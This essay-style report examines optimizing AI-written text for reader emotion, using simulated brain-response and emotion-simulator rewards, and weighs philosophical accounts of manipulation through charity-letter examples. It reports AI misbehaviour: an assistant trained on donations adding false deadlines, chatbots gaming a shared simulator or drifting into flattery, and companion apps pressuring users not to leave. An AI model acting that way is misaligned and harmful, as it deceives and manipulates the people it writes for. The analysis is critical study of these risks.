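Software can guess a reader's emotion more accurately if it also considers the text. A burst of sweat during a deathbed scene is more likely to mean grief than amusement. Context likewise changes how people read faces. *Context Reconsidered* gives the example of a close-up of Serena Williams's face, which viewers interpret differently once they learn that she has just beaten her sister at the 2008 US Open. But in the deathbed case, the software infers grief from the text, and the wristband shows only that the reader reacted. The software would also label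 a reader as grieving if they were furious at the author for killing off a parent to make readers cry.

Signals from the face and body also don't indicate whether a feeling was worth having. A donor's heart may pound from compassion or from panic about the deadline, and the operator has to ask her whether she is glad she felt that way.

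## Simulated readers and predicted brain responses

An operator can also tune an assistant for emotion without real readers by using simulated ones, which are models that predict how a person would respond to a text. A simulated reader can score thousands of drafts overnight, including drafts with false deadlines, without alarming anyone. Some simulated readers predict brain activity, while others are language models that play a person and report that person's mood. In both cases, the operator must also infer a real reader's response from the simulated one.

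### A model of the average brain

On March 26, 2026, Meta released TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI scans (Meta AI, *Introducing TRIBE v2*). fMRI (functional magnetic resonance imaging) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which peak about five seconds after a stimulus. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes how the model works.

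1. Three existing AI models convert a video, its soundtrack and its transcript into lists of numbers. The one that handles the transcript is the language model Llama 3.2.
2. A further neural network combines these numbers over windows of 100 seconds.
3. Its last layer gives the predicted activity, second by second, at 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

The team used more than 1,000 hours of scans from 720 people. It trained the model on only 25 of them, who together had spent about 450 hours in the scanner, and kept the other 695 for testing. Participants watched films and clips or listened to stories, and nobody read silently, so to score a written text, users first have software read it aloud.

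For people who were not in its training data, the model's predictions matched the group's average response more closely than most individuals' own scans did. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, the correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median individual. The model also correctly predicted two of the regions that respond more to sentences about emotional pain than to sentences about physical pain. These results are good evidence about the average cortical response of people listening to speech, but weaker evidence about any one reader, such as someone who reads the story about the dying parent a month after a funeral.

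### From a brain map to "engagement"

Four days after the release, Metehan Yesilyurt, who works on search-engine optimization, published a free tool called NeuralSEO. In *How I Turned Meta AI's Brain Scanner Model Into a Free SEO Tool*, Yesilyurt (2026) explains that it scores an opening paragraph for "hook strength", "engagement", "salience" and "retention", then offers to have Google's Gemini rewrite it. For headlines, Gemini writes 10 to 20 versions and the tool ranks them by predicted brain activity. An operator could use the same procedure for fundraising letters. In *Meta Built a Brain Simulator*, Ethan (2026), a video creator, describes rewriting clips until every moment passes a threshold. Meta has not promoted TRIBE v2 for advertising, according to The Keyword.

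TRIBE v2 predicts brain activity, and Yesilyurt chose which activity to count as engagement but reports no comparison with real readers or clicks. Another tool, *Ad Brain Scorer*, infers "emotional engagement" from activity in the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference, which means reasoning from activity in a brain region to a mental state. Experiments have mostly tested the other direction, showing that the region is active when people are in that state. Reverse inference has the same weakness as inferring anger from a scowl, because the same sign can accompany different states. The insula, for example, also responds to pain and disgust.

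In *Inverting Foundation Models of Brain Function with Simulation-Based Inference*, Bracher, Intes and Radev (2026) used predicted brain maps to estimate the emotional tone that headlines had been written to convey. They drew random values for valence, arousal and four other qualities, such as formality, and had a language model write five headlines to match. A synthetic voice read the headlines, and TRIBE v2 predicted the brain's response. Using 10,000 such sets from each of two language models, they trained a neural network to estimate the original values from the brain maps. On new headlines, its estimates were closer to the true values than those of a language model that rated the headlines directly, though that model had not been trained on thousands of examples.

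However, nobody read or heard these headlines. Bracher and colleagues instructed the writing model to use words like "crisis" for low valence and verbs like "explodes" for high arousal. TRIBE v2 receives the words themselves through Llama, so the experiment shows that the predicted map retains information about the vocabulary, not that "explodes" excites anyone. The researchers acknowledge that their results concern what the model encodes, not human brain activity. The estimates were also less accurate for headlines by a language model whose work wasn't in the network's training data.

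They are interested in searching for texts, images or videos that would produce a desired brain response. They name neuromarketing as one use, and suggest using predicted responses to optimize material before paying for studies with people. A charity could then search for the letter whose predicted response is closest to the brain map for high arousal. If the map mostly reflects vocabulary, the search will return letters full of explosive verbs.

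### Tests against what people do

If brain activity predicts what people do, an operator may be able to use it without knowing which mental state it reflects, which would avoid reverse inference altogether. *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay heatmaps* (Sahu and Pandey, 2026) summarizes earlier research that gives some support to this approach. Real scans of small groups have helped to predict which songs become popular, which crowdfunding projects succeed and which newspaper articles people share. The crowdfunding result is particularly relevant to a charity.

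Sahu and Pandey tested whether predicted scans work too. They ran TRIBE v2 on the first minute of 48 YouTube videos and reduced each second to one number,

$$e_t = \sqrt{\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V} P_{t,v}^2},$$

where $P_{t,v}$ is the predicted activity at point $v$ of the cortex and $V$ is the number of points. This is close to what NeuralSEO calls engagement, which Yesilyurt describes as the global level of activation. They compared it with YouTube's record of which moments viewers replay most. After they allowed for people's tendency to replay certain parts of any video, the average correlation was 0.06, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. The loudness of the soundtrack did about as well, at 0.04. The score didn't predict which videos had more views or likes either, although all 48 were already popular, which makes that a weak test.

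They also trained a program to find any pattern in the predicted brain activity that went with replays. Its correlation with replays was 0.47, the same as that of a guess that ignored brain activity and used the average replay curve of the other videos. A company that skipped this comparison could have sold the program as a working predictor of attention.

Memory is a somewhat better case. In *Predicted Cortex Is Not a Domain-General Prior*, Rodrigues (2026) predicted how well people remember short videos, once from TRIBE v2's brain maps and once from the visual features the model computes before it predicts any brain activity. This is the right comparison because the maps can't contain anything that wasn't already in the video and can, at best, rearrange it in a more useful way.

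| Set of videos | Correlation using brain maps | Correlation using visual features |
|---|---|---|
| Memento10k (499 clips) | 0.544 | 0.594 |
| VideoMem (820 clips) | 0.415 | 0.368 |

The brain maps helped on one set and did worse on the other. Rodrigues had predicted that they would perform better on the first. An operator considering a "retention" score should therefore check whether an ordinary language model predicts readers' memory just as well. Neither experiment used written text.

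### What the model leaves out

The studies that predicted how well songs and crowdfunding projects would do relied heavily on activity in the nucleus accumbens, a reward region deep in the brain. d'Ascoli and colleagues predict activity in the accumbens, the amygdala and six other regions below the cortex, but two to three times less accurately than in the cortex. The public version of their model covers only the cortex. Tools built on it therefore can't predict activity in the region with perhaps the best record of predicting what people choose, which Sahu and Pandey consider one of the main limits of their test.

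TRIBE v2 also doesn't account for a reader's purpose. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) compared the model's predictions with a study of 20 people who answered questions about two types of chart in a scanner. The model correctly predicted which chart would produce more activity in 11 of 14 cortical areas. Most of the agreement was in areas that process vision, while differences in the frontal areas were among the smallest. One likely reason is that the people had a question to answer, whereas the model received only the picture. A donor working out whether she can afford $50 also has a question to answer, so the same problem may affect NeuralSEO, which uses predicted activity in frontal areas to predict whether readers will stay.

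The model's good overall accuracy makes other gaps easy to miss. In *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model*, Strawa (2026) found that TRIBE v2 puts the response to motion in the right place but lacks two of the best-established maps in neuroscience, for the position of things a person sees and for the pitch of sounds. The missing visual map was predictable, because the model averages its visual features over the whole image. These maps hardly matter for a letter. But d'Ascoli and colleagues had validated the model on faces, places and language, and it took an outsider to find these errors elsewhere. Nobody has done a comparable audit for compassion or dread.

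The predictions are also too coarse for judging individual words. Bracher and colleagues found that maps from neighbouring seconds correlated at around 0.95, so the predicted response barely changes across a headline.

### Rewarding a simulated mood

A language model can simulate a reader without reference to the brain. Grammarly's Reader Reactions uses such a model to advise the writer. *RLVER* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Chinese company Tencent, used one to supply the reward when training a chatbot to comfort people.

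1. A language model receives a character to play, with a personality, a background, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. It might be a student under stress.
2. The chatbot replies to the character's opening message.
3. The simulated user reasons about how the reply would make the character feel, changes an emotion score between 0 and 100, and writes the next message.
4. After at most ten turns, the final score $e_T$ becomes the reward for the whole conversation, $r = e_T/100$.

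The chatbot was a small, 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. Its average score on a benchmark of emotional conversations rose from 13.3 to 79.2, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then a leading model. The share of conversations that ended very badly fell from 76 to 9 percent, and its mathematical ability barely declined. These results show that a simulated mood can change how a model writes, and they are much more impressive than anything researchers have achieved with sensors.

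It is weaker evidence about comfort, because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, simulated the user in both training and the benchmark. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates a certain kind of sympathy, the chatbot learns to supply it and then scores well for it. Gao and colleagues could see quality fall while a proxy rose because they had a second model standing in for the human judges. A benchmark that uses the same simulator as training would not show such a fall.

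Wang and colleagues also tested the chatbot with a stricter simulated user, which accepted fewer of its approaches and revealed less about its feelings. The chatbot's score fell to 59.6. This doesn't prove that it had exploited the first simulator, since a stricter one would lower any chatbot's score. However, the stricter simulator was still DeepSeek-V3, playing a different character. Surprisingly, a chatbot trained with the stricter user did worse on the same test, scoring 44.7, apparently because it received too little positive feedback to learn from.

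Wang and colleagues call the reward "verifiable" because the simulator derives each change in the score from explicit reasoning about the character and the conversation. This makes the score consistent and easy to inspect, but a consistent score can still be wrong. In mathematics, where the term comes from, a program can check an answer against the correct one. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls empathetic dialogue "inherently non-verifiable" because no reply is uniquely correct. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that the simulator's scores correlate strongly with an established psychological questionnaire about relationships. That would be reassuring for ordinary conversations, but not necessarily for the unusual replies a model discovers when it trains against the score.

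The chatbot learned to praise users more and restate their problems more often, and it still rarely gave advice. Wang and colleagues see this as a shift from shallow solutions to real empathy, but it could also be the start of the flattery that OpenAI had to remove from GPT-4o. A person whose plan is bad may need advice more than praise, and a score for how they feel at the end of the conversation won't show that.

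Later projects have tried to make the simulated user harder to please. *EIBench* (2026) gives it separate scores for anger and trust, and instructs it not to change them much in response to one kind line. *Dual-Loop Self-Evolution via Verifiable Emotion Feedback for Multi-Turn Empathetic Dialogue* (2026) had three people rate conversations from RLVER and other systems across 100 scenarios, without knowing which system had produced each one. Their ratings are a useful check on the simulated user's scores, but onlookers may judge a sympathetic reply differently from the person who needed it.

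An operator could adapt RLVER to the flood letter by having a language model play a donor and update a score after each paragraph. For the short story, the score would have to measure how moved the simulated reader is instead of how cheerful, and the operator would have to check whether pages that score high also move people.

### The chain of proxies

Using predicted brain activity as a reward relies on four steps: from the text to a simulated response, from that to a real reader's response, from that to a feeling, and from the feeling to whether it was good for the reader to feel that way. A simulated mood skips the bodily response and represents the feeling directly.

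| Link | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|
| Text to simulated response | A computer calculates this exactly, although TRIBE v2 needs a synthetic voice to read the text aloud |
| Simulated brain response to real one | d'Ascoli and colleagues tested it on average responses to films and speech, but not on silent reading |
| Real response to feeling | Many studies have tested it for faces and bodies, and individual readings are ambiguous |
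| Simulated mood to feeling | Wang and colleagues cite a correlation with a questionnaire, and annotators have rated conversations from outside |
| Feeling to value | Neither TRIBE v2's tests nor RLVER's benchmark addresses it |

Even if every link held up fairly well, the whole chain might not. Suppose that predicted arousal has a correlation of 0.6 with the arousal readers feel, and that felt arousal has a correlation of 0.6 with their later endorsement. If the errors in the two links are unrelated, predicted arousal has a correlation of $0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ with endorsement. But the errors may be related. In general, the correlation between the two ends can be as low as

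$$r_{12}r_{23} - \sqrt{(1-r_{12}^2)(1-r_{23}^2)} = 0.36 - 0.64 = -0.28,$$

where $r_{12}$ and $r_{23}$ are the correlations for the two links. This could happen if the simulator gives extra credit to alarm, which readers later resent. The operator would then be training its assistant to write letters that people regret, using two proxies that had each passed a respectable test.

Testing the links separately is therefore not enough. An operator could have a simulator score 200 letters, send them to real readers, and later show those readers the facts and ask whether they were glad to have been moved. It would need to repeat the test with letters the assistant wrote after training on the score, because those are most likely to score well through the simulator's mistakes. Until someone has done this, a simulated reader is better suited to choosing which drafts to test on real readers than to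 replacing those readers.

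## When moving a reader becomes manipulation

An operator can check a simulated reader against real ones to learn whether its letters move people as predicted, but not whether it was fair to move them that way. People who would let the writer choose the aim also need to answer that question, because their view relies on limiting the means a writer may use. Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between giving people good reasons and forcing them. Three versions of the charity's letter show where philosophers disagree.

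- **The vivid letter** is an accurate description of one family's ruined kitchen. A fundraiser chose this family because its case shows what the flood did and what a gift would repair.
- **The deadline letter** has the same description, plus a false statement that gifts after midnight will come too late.
- **The sensor-picked letter** is also accurate. The assistant drafted accounts of 50 flooded families, a panel read them while wearing wristbands, and software picked the account that raised skin conductance most. Nobody considered anything else about it.

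If the software picks the same family as the fundraiser, the vivid letter and the sensor-picked letter could be identical.

### Why an appeal to emotion is not enough

The simplest test for manipulation would be whether a letter arouses emotion. Aristotle seems to favor this test at the start of his *Rhetoric* (fourth century BC), where he compares moving jurors to anger, envy or pity to bending a ruler before using it. Yet much of his second book explains how to arouse these emotions. He may object only to emotion that has nothing to do with the case. He defines pity as pain at a serious harm that seems to have come to someone who doesn't deserve it, and that we could imagine happening to us or to someone close to us. A donor who pities the family has therefore already judged that the harm is serious and undeserved, and if she is right about both, her pity is a response to the facts.

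Modern philosophers have further reasons to reject the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) points out that graphic pictures of smoking's effects aren't obviously manipulative, even for people who already know the facts. The Golden Rule also relies partly on feeling, since it asks people to imagine being treated as they treat others. Emotions also direct attention. Fear makes people notice an approaching tornado, and a reader who feels nothing about the kitchen may miss the most important fact in the letter.

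The test would also miss manipulation that involves little emotion, such as a surgeon steering a patient towards an operation by quoting the survival rate instead of the death rate. This matters for AI because it may succeed as a fundraiser more through facts than through emotional appeals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people chat by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, then let them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 percent. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what donations achieve. People also rated the AI as more emotionally stirring than the canvassers, but they rated it higher on all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire,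 perhaps because it had convinced them. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision.

Simon (2026) draws a more promising distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. Persuaders give people reasons they can inspect and reject, while manipulators deceive them. By this standard, the deadline letter is manipulative. But people may not inspect the reasons they get. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. The sensor-picked letter is also a problem for Simon's distinction, because everything in it is true.

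### Bypassing reason

*An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) traces the most popular account of manipulation to Lawrence Stern, who defined it as bypassing or subverting someone's rational or moral capacities to get a result. Subliminal advertising would clearly bypass these capacities if it worked as well as people imagine. But few everyday tactics work that way. For example, someone being guilt-tripped is still thinking about what to do.

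If "bypassing" means any influence other than rational argument, the definition covers far too much. Cohen's examples are smiling at a clerk and dressing smartly for a job interview. Defenders of the definition could count fitting emotions as rational, but they would then have to say which emotions are fitting, which was the original problem.

The definition doesn't even explain the deadline letter very well. A donor who believes the deadline may reason that the family needs money and late gifts won't help, so she should give now. Her reasoning is valid, but one of her premises is false. Panic might stop her from thinking further, but the letter would be objectionable even if she stayed calm.

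### Hidden influence

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who write about online manipulation, define it as hidden influence, where the targets don't know how someone is influencing them and couldn't easily find out. This definition fits Iago, who convinces Othello in Shakespeare's *Othello* that his wife is unfaithful, but it misses a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone, because the parent can see exactly what is going on. Some philosophers reply that manipulators hide their intentions rather than their influence, but the teenager's intention is obvious too.

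A donor who reads the vivid letter knows that the charity is trying to move her and can see how. In the deadline letter, the charity conceals the most important fact. In the sensor-picked letter, she can read about the kitchen but doesn't know that the charity used wristbands to choose the story. By this definition, the charity could fix this by disclosing in a footnote that it chose the story because it made test readers sweat most.

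Part of the appeal of the definition is the idea that people can't resist an influence they haven't noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides some evidence about this. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of these then had a single openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

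The experiment undermines the assumption that the best-hidden influence is the most dangerous, because the open chatbot changed far more minds than the covert one. An operator that looked only for hidden influence would have missed the open chatbot. The experiment doesn't refute the definition, since a failed attempt at manipulation can still be manipulation. It also doesn't show that concealment weakens an argument, because the covert chatbot had to wait for the subject to come up, while the open one could spend a whole conversation on it.

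Wei and colleagues studied concealment closer to that of the sensor-picked letter. Once the researchers told participants that their chatbot was receiving their heart rate and pupil size, its advantage in perceived persuasiveness fell from 1.42 points to 0.33. Disclosure may have had less effect on opinions. Over the whole study, people moved towards the chatbot's position in 53 percent of conversations when it had the data and 26 percent when it didn't. The researchers found no evidence that this gap depended on whether people knew, but with only 24 participants, they could easily have missed a difference. The disclosure also always came halfway through, so tiredness could explain the lower ratings. Still, a footnote about wristbands might lower donors' opinion of a letter without changing how much they give.

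### Trickery and pressure

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) describes the mind as having three levers, for belief, desire and emotion, and manipulation as an attempt to move one of them away from its ideal setting. Beliefs are ideal when they are true and the person attends to the relevant ones. Desires are ideal when the person most wants to do what they think they have most reason to do. Emotions are ideal when they suit the situation, rest on true beliefs and draw attention to what matters.

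Even true statements can violate these ideals. In one of Noggle's examples, Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, hoping that anxiety will make her give in. The risk is real but has nothing to do with the holidays. Similarly, if the charity planned to spend its donations on clearing roads, an accurate description of a kitchen would be a red herring. The vivid letter and the sensor-picked letter are both acceptable if the money will repair kitchens and the pity is in proportion to the damage. The deadline letter isn't acceptable, because it gives the donor a false belief and a fear based on it.

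Philosophers who favor this approach disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle uses the manipulator's own ideals, so someone who sincerely believes a fear is justified doesn't manipulate people by spreading it. Others prefer an objective standard. Anne Barnhill adds that the faulty belief, desire or emotion must typically or probably be against the influenced person's self-interest, so a lie that saves a donor from a scam would not count as manipulation.

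The hardest cases for all these versions are those in which the person being manipulated makes no mistake. In *Interpersonal Manipulation*, Klenk describes Mark, a terrible cook who tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself unless she eats his food. Carola may believe nothing false, and her worry is reasonable, but Mark is clearly manipulating her.

Mark's threat fits better with the idea that manipulation is pressure short of coercion. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, writing about medical consent, give the example of a patient who takes a drug mainly because the doctor will be upset otherwise. But Iago ruins Othello with hints and hardly any pressure, so most philosophers who discuss pressure treat it as only one way to manipulate. Pressure also doesn't explain what is wrong with the deadline letter, because a real matching offer that ended at midnight would create just as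 much pressure, and few people would object to it.

Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure leaves unclear what the two have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a later theory by Noggle, in which both cause mistakes. Trickery gives people a faulty belief or feeling, and pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement.

### Carelessness about reasons

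Klenk thinks philosophers have focused too much on what manipulators intend and not enough on what they fail to care about. In one of his cases, a politician who doesn't care about the environment discovers that voters do. She gives them good arguments for protecting it, and they elect her. The voters believe nothing false about the environment, but she chose those arguments only because they worked.

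He therefore defines manipulation as negligent influence. The manipulator doesn't care whether a method reveals reasons, that is, whether it helps the other person recognize what they have reason to do and act on it. A picture or a show of emotion can reveal reasons, just as an argument can. His main test is whether the influencer would have chosen a different method if this one hadn't revealed reasons. If not, the influence is manipulative.

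Moti Gorin similarly sees manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons, even if the target reasons well. Massimo Renzo requires a more hostile intention. The manipulator must aim to make people respond badly to their reasons, so that they do the wrong thing or do the right thing for the wrong reason.

The politician is also the hardest case for Klenk's own account. Her voters heard good arguments for a sensible policy, and many people would call her a hypocrite without thinking she had manipulated anyone. Klenk also accepts that lovers and parents often manipulate in his sense and that this can be harmless, so an operator that adopted his definition would still have to work out which manipulation to avoid. All three philosophers need to say which reasons they mean, because what is best for the donor may differ from what is morally best.

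### The sensor-picked letter

The table shows which letters count as manipulative on each account.

| Account | Vivid letter | Deadline letter | Sensor-picked letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing or subverting reason | Only if pity is irrational | Yes, if a false premise subverts reason | Only if pity is irrational |
| Hidden influence | No | Yes | Yes, unless the charity discloses the test |
| Trickery | No, if the pity is fitting | Yes | No, if the pity is fitting |
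| Pressure | No | Yes | No |
| Carelessness about reasons (Klenk) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intent to undermine reasons (Renzo) | No | Yes | No |

People who disagree about the sensor-picked letter mostly disagree about whether to judge the letter itself or how it was chosen. The best argument for judging the letter itself is that two donors could receive identical letters, one chosen by the fundraiser and one by the software. They would learn the same facts, feel the same pity and give for the same reasons. If the first donor has no complaint, it is hard to see what complaint the second could have. Writers have also always learned from their audiences, and a comedian who keeps the jokes that got laughs doesn't seem to be manipulating anyone.

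People who judge the process can compare the operator to a doctor who prescribes whichever pill earns the highest commission. Sometimes the pill will be the right one and the patient will recover, but the doctor has still treated her badly. The philosopher Claudia Mills writes that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason can serve them as well as a good one. The sensor-picked letter contained good reasons only by luck. A donor probably assumes that somebody at the charity thought this family's situation was a good reason to give, but nobody did.

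Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on political opinions support the worry about luck. The number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. If the same is true of fundraising, an assistant trained to raise donations would gain little by making sure its claims are true.

A careless process can also spoil the product when every sentence is true. Suppose that flood losses follow a bell curve, with an average of $10,000 per family and a standard deviation of $3,000, and that readers sweat more the more a family lost. The worst-hit of 50 families will typically be about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, so the software will pick a family that lost about

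$$10{,}000 + 2.25 \times 3{,}000 = 16{,}750$$

dollars. A donor who takes this family to be typical will overestimate the damage by two thirds. Even those who judge only the product should object to that. The charity could prevent the mistake by stating the average loss, and it would need to do the same if a fundraiser had deliberately looked for the worst case.

For a single letter, intuition favors the product view, because a donor who receives the same letter either way has lost nothing. But an operator is choosing a procedure that will produce thousands of letters, and some of them will be bad. The operator can meet most of the objection by changing the order of the steps. If a fundraiser first removes every story that is false, irrelevant or misleadingly extreme, and then uses the wristbands' sweat readings to choose among the rest, a story that gave donors no good reason to give could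 not have been chosen. The procedure then passes Klenk's counterfactual test, even though the final choice still depends on those readings.

Some philosophers think the search for a definition is a mistake. Cohen's examples of manipulation in an ordinary morning include charity letters that use pictures and stories to stir pity, and setting one's own alarm clock ten minutes fast. He thinks manipulation has no sharp boundary and isn't typically bad. Barnhill suggests asking what feature of an influence prompts people to call it manipulative, and whether that feature is a problem. The feature is a lie in the deadline letter, and in the sensor-picked letter it is that nobody checked whether the story was a fair one to tell.

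### Manipulation without a manipulator

Suppose the operator rewards its assistant for donations, and the assistant learns to add deadlines. The charity's staff approve a hundred drafts in an afternoon without noticing the deadlines. A donor reads one and panics. Nobody wanted to deceive her, so under Noggle's 1996 definition no person has manipulated her, although her experience is the same as if someone had.

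One could insist that manipulation requires intent and that this was only an accident, or say that it requires no intent at all. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Introduction and overview of chapters*, summarize several positions in between. Jessica Pepp and her co-authors suggest that people might talk as if machines manipulated them, even if this isn't literally true. Massimiliano Cappuccio and his co-authors describe the manipulation that results from maximizing engagement as an emergent phenomenon that can't be traced to any one person's intentions. Klenk's own chapter separates being manipulated from manipulating. He argues that a person can be manipulated if an injustice explains their state of mind in the right way, whether or not the technology has intentions.

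These proposals make it possible to call the donor manipulated, but they don't identify who should have prevented it. Marcia Baron's account is more useful for that. She thinks that someone can manipulate by aiming to get another person to do something while being reckless about the means, without being aware of having that intention. The charity and the operator both fit this description, in different ways. The charity wanted the donation and was the only party that knew there was no deadline. The operator wanted higher scores and knew that its reward took no account of truth. It could also have noticed the same invention appearing in the letters of hundreds of charities, which no single charity could see. The charity is therefore responsible for the false statement, and the operator for a training process that encouraged it. (Some legal definitions avoid the question of intent by covering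 harmful effects as well as purposes.)

The model's intentions, if it has any, make little difference to this. If operators could blame the model, they would have less reason to examine what they were rewarding.

### Fiction, sentimentality and compulsion

The story about the dying parent contains one false statement after another, but nobody minds because readers know it is fiction, have chosen to be moved, and aren't being asked for money. On a literal reading of Noggle's ideals, grief for a woman who never existed would be faulty because it rests on nothing true. The test for fiction therefore has to be whether the grief fits the story. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions playing on the emotions in drama as a case where manipulation may not be wrong at all.

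But readers consent only to the kind of text they think they are reading. People who weep over the death of the author's mother in a memoir and then learn that she is alive have much the same complaint as the donor who believed the false deadline.

Readers can also object that a story is sentimental. In *Practical Criticism* (1929), I. A. Richards called a response sentimental if it is too great for the occasion. The philosopher Mary Midgley instead argued in *Brutality and Sentimentality* (1979) that sentimental people misrepresent the world to indulge their feelings. Her version is more useful for judging an assistant because it concerns how the writer portrays the subject, not just how strongly readers react.

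Aristotle defined pity as a response to undeserved suffering, so an assistant rewarded for tears might go wrong by making the mother's suffering seem less deserved. In the author's draft, she has favorites among her children and is rude to the nurse. The assistant removes the favoritism, then the rudeness, and readers cry more each time. Next it makes the brother who stayed away heartless, so that her patience with him is more touching. Mark Jefferson argued in *What Is Wrong with Sentimentality?* (1983) that sentimental people invent this kind of innocence, and that the invention can make them brutal towards anyone who seems to threaten it, as the brother does in this story.

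Robert Solomon defended sentimentality against such critics. He argued that every emotion, including love and anger, involves selecting and simplifying, and that critics are harder on tender feelings because they find them embarrassing. He also argued that crying over a novel doesn't stop people from helping others. Solomon is right that tenderness isn't a fault, and a story can leave out the rude remarks without becoming dishonest. But his defence doesn't justify a story that gets dying wrong. A reader who has spent months looking after a parent would notice, and might find the perfect mother insulting.

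Optimizing for reader endorsement has the same problem. In *The Unbearable Lightness of Being* (1984), Milan Kundera describes two tears that people shed at the sight of children running on grass. They shed the first for the children and the second for how nice it is to be moved, together with all mankind, by such a sight. Kundera thinks the second tear makes kitsch. A reader who sheds it would tell the operator that it was good to have been moved, so an assistant that optimizes for endorsement could learn to write kitsch, unless readers also hear from someone who has seen a parent die.

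Compulsion is a separate objection, because even a truthful story can keep people reading when they would rather stop. A reader might plan to stop at eleven but still be reading at two because every chapter ends on a cliffhanger. On Noggle's later theory this may be manipulative pressure, since she is acting against her better judgement. But many people buy thrillers hoping for this, so it matters whether she wants the book to compel her like this, which is a second-order desire in Frankfurt's sense.

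An operator that earns money from time spent reading has a reason to create suspense everywhere, even where the story gives the author no reason to. It can also add incentives unrelated to the story, such as a badge for reading 30 days in a row. Gorin's chapter in the collection that Jongepier and Klenk introduce criticizes Twitter for incentives of this kind, because likes and retweets give people "game reasons" for what they post. The badge likewise gives people a game reason to open a story they no longer care about. Some readers enjoy staying up all night with a story, and others wish they could stop. The operator could tell them apart by asking readers at 11 p.m. whether they want to go on, then checking who says no but keeps reading.

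## Whether readers later endorse what moved them

A reader who says at 11 p.m. that she wants to stop, but is still reading at 2 a.m., is acting against her own judgement. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that such conflicts are common. Lerman's reasoning, which is not backed by new data, is that fast, emotional responses happen more often than considered ones and vary less from person to person, so a system that learns to predict behaviour learns mostly from them. If these conflicts were rare, an operator could measure emotion and skip the questionnaire, because readers would nearly always endorse what had moved them.

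A good test would record people's reactions to a text, wait for the feeling to pass, tell them how the text was produced, and ask whether they were glad of its effect. Researchers have mostly studied other things. Almost all the evidence comes from people who scrolled through tweets, rated answers or talked to chatbots, and hardly any from people who wore sensors or read prose.

### Tweets people react to and tweets they want

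In 2023 Twitter ranked its main feed by predicting how each user would react to a tweet, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering on it. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether people wanted the tweets this system chose. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then read both sets in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

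The algorithm's tweets aroused more of all four emotions in the survey: anger (by 0.27 standard deviations), happiness and anxiety (0.12 each) and sadness (0.09). Users also wanted them more than the recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent political ones, by 0.18. Both differences are small. If the ratings followed bell curves, users would rate a random tweet from the algorithm above a random recent one about 52 percent of the time, and about 45 percent of the time if both were political.

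The overall result counts slightly against Lerman, since ranking by reactions gave people a little more of what they wanted. The exception was the subject on which the algorithm mainly amplified anger. An operator that checked only the average would conclude that reactions match preferences, and miss the one kind of text where they don't. Fundraising letters could be that kind of text for an assistant that also drafts memos and wedding speeches.

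Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user most wanted to see. It was happier and less angry, and it contained less partisan hostility, but almost all of that last improvement came from dropping attacks on the user's own side. Asking people what they want therefore introduces its own bias, in favor of their political side.

The study shows that people react to some things they say they don't want, but the users answered right after reading each tweet, so it doesn't show whether they changed their minds afterwards.

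### Goodbyes that keep people talking

AI companion apps offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners, and many of them earn more the longer people talk. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how these chatbots respond when a user says goodbye. They had a language model play the user in 200 conversations on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4 percent of the replies to a goodbye put emotional pressure on the user to stay. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

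The team then tested five of these tactics and a neutral reply on 1,161 American adults, who had each chatted with a companion for 15 minutes and then said goodbye to it. In a separate experiment, 1,137 other people read a short exchange that ended in one of the replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Chatbot's reply to a goodbye | Messages the user then sent (average) | Intention to quit the app (other people, average out of 100) |
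|---|---|---|
| Neutral (wording differed between the experiments) | 0.23 | 45.6 |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 3.60 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 73.8 |
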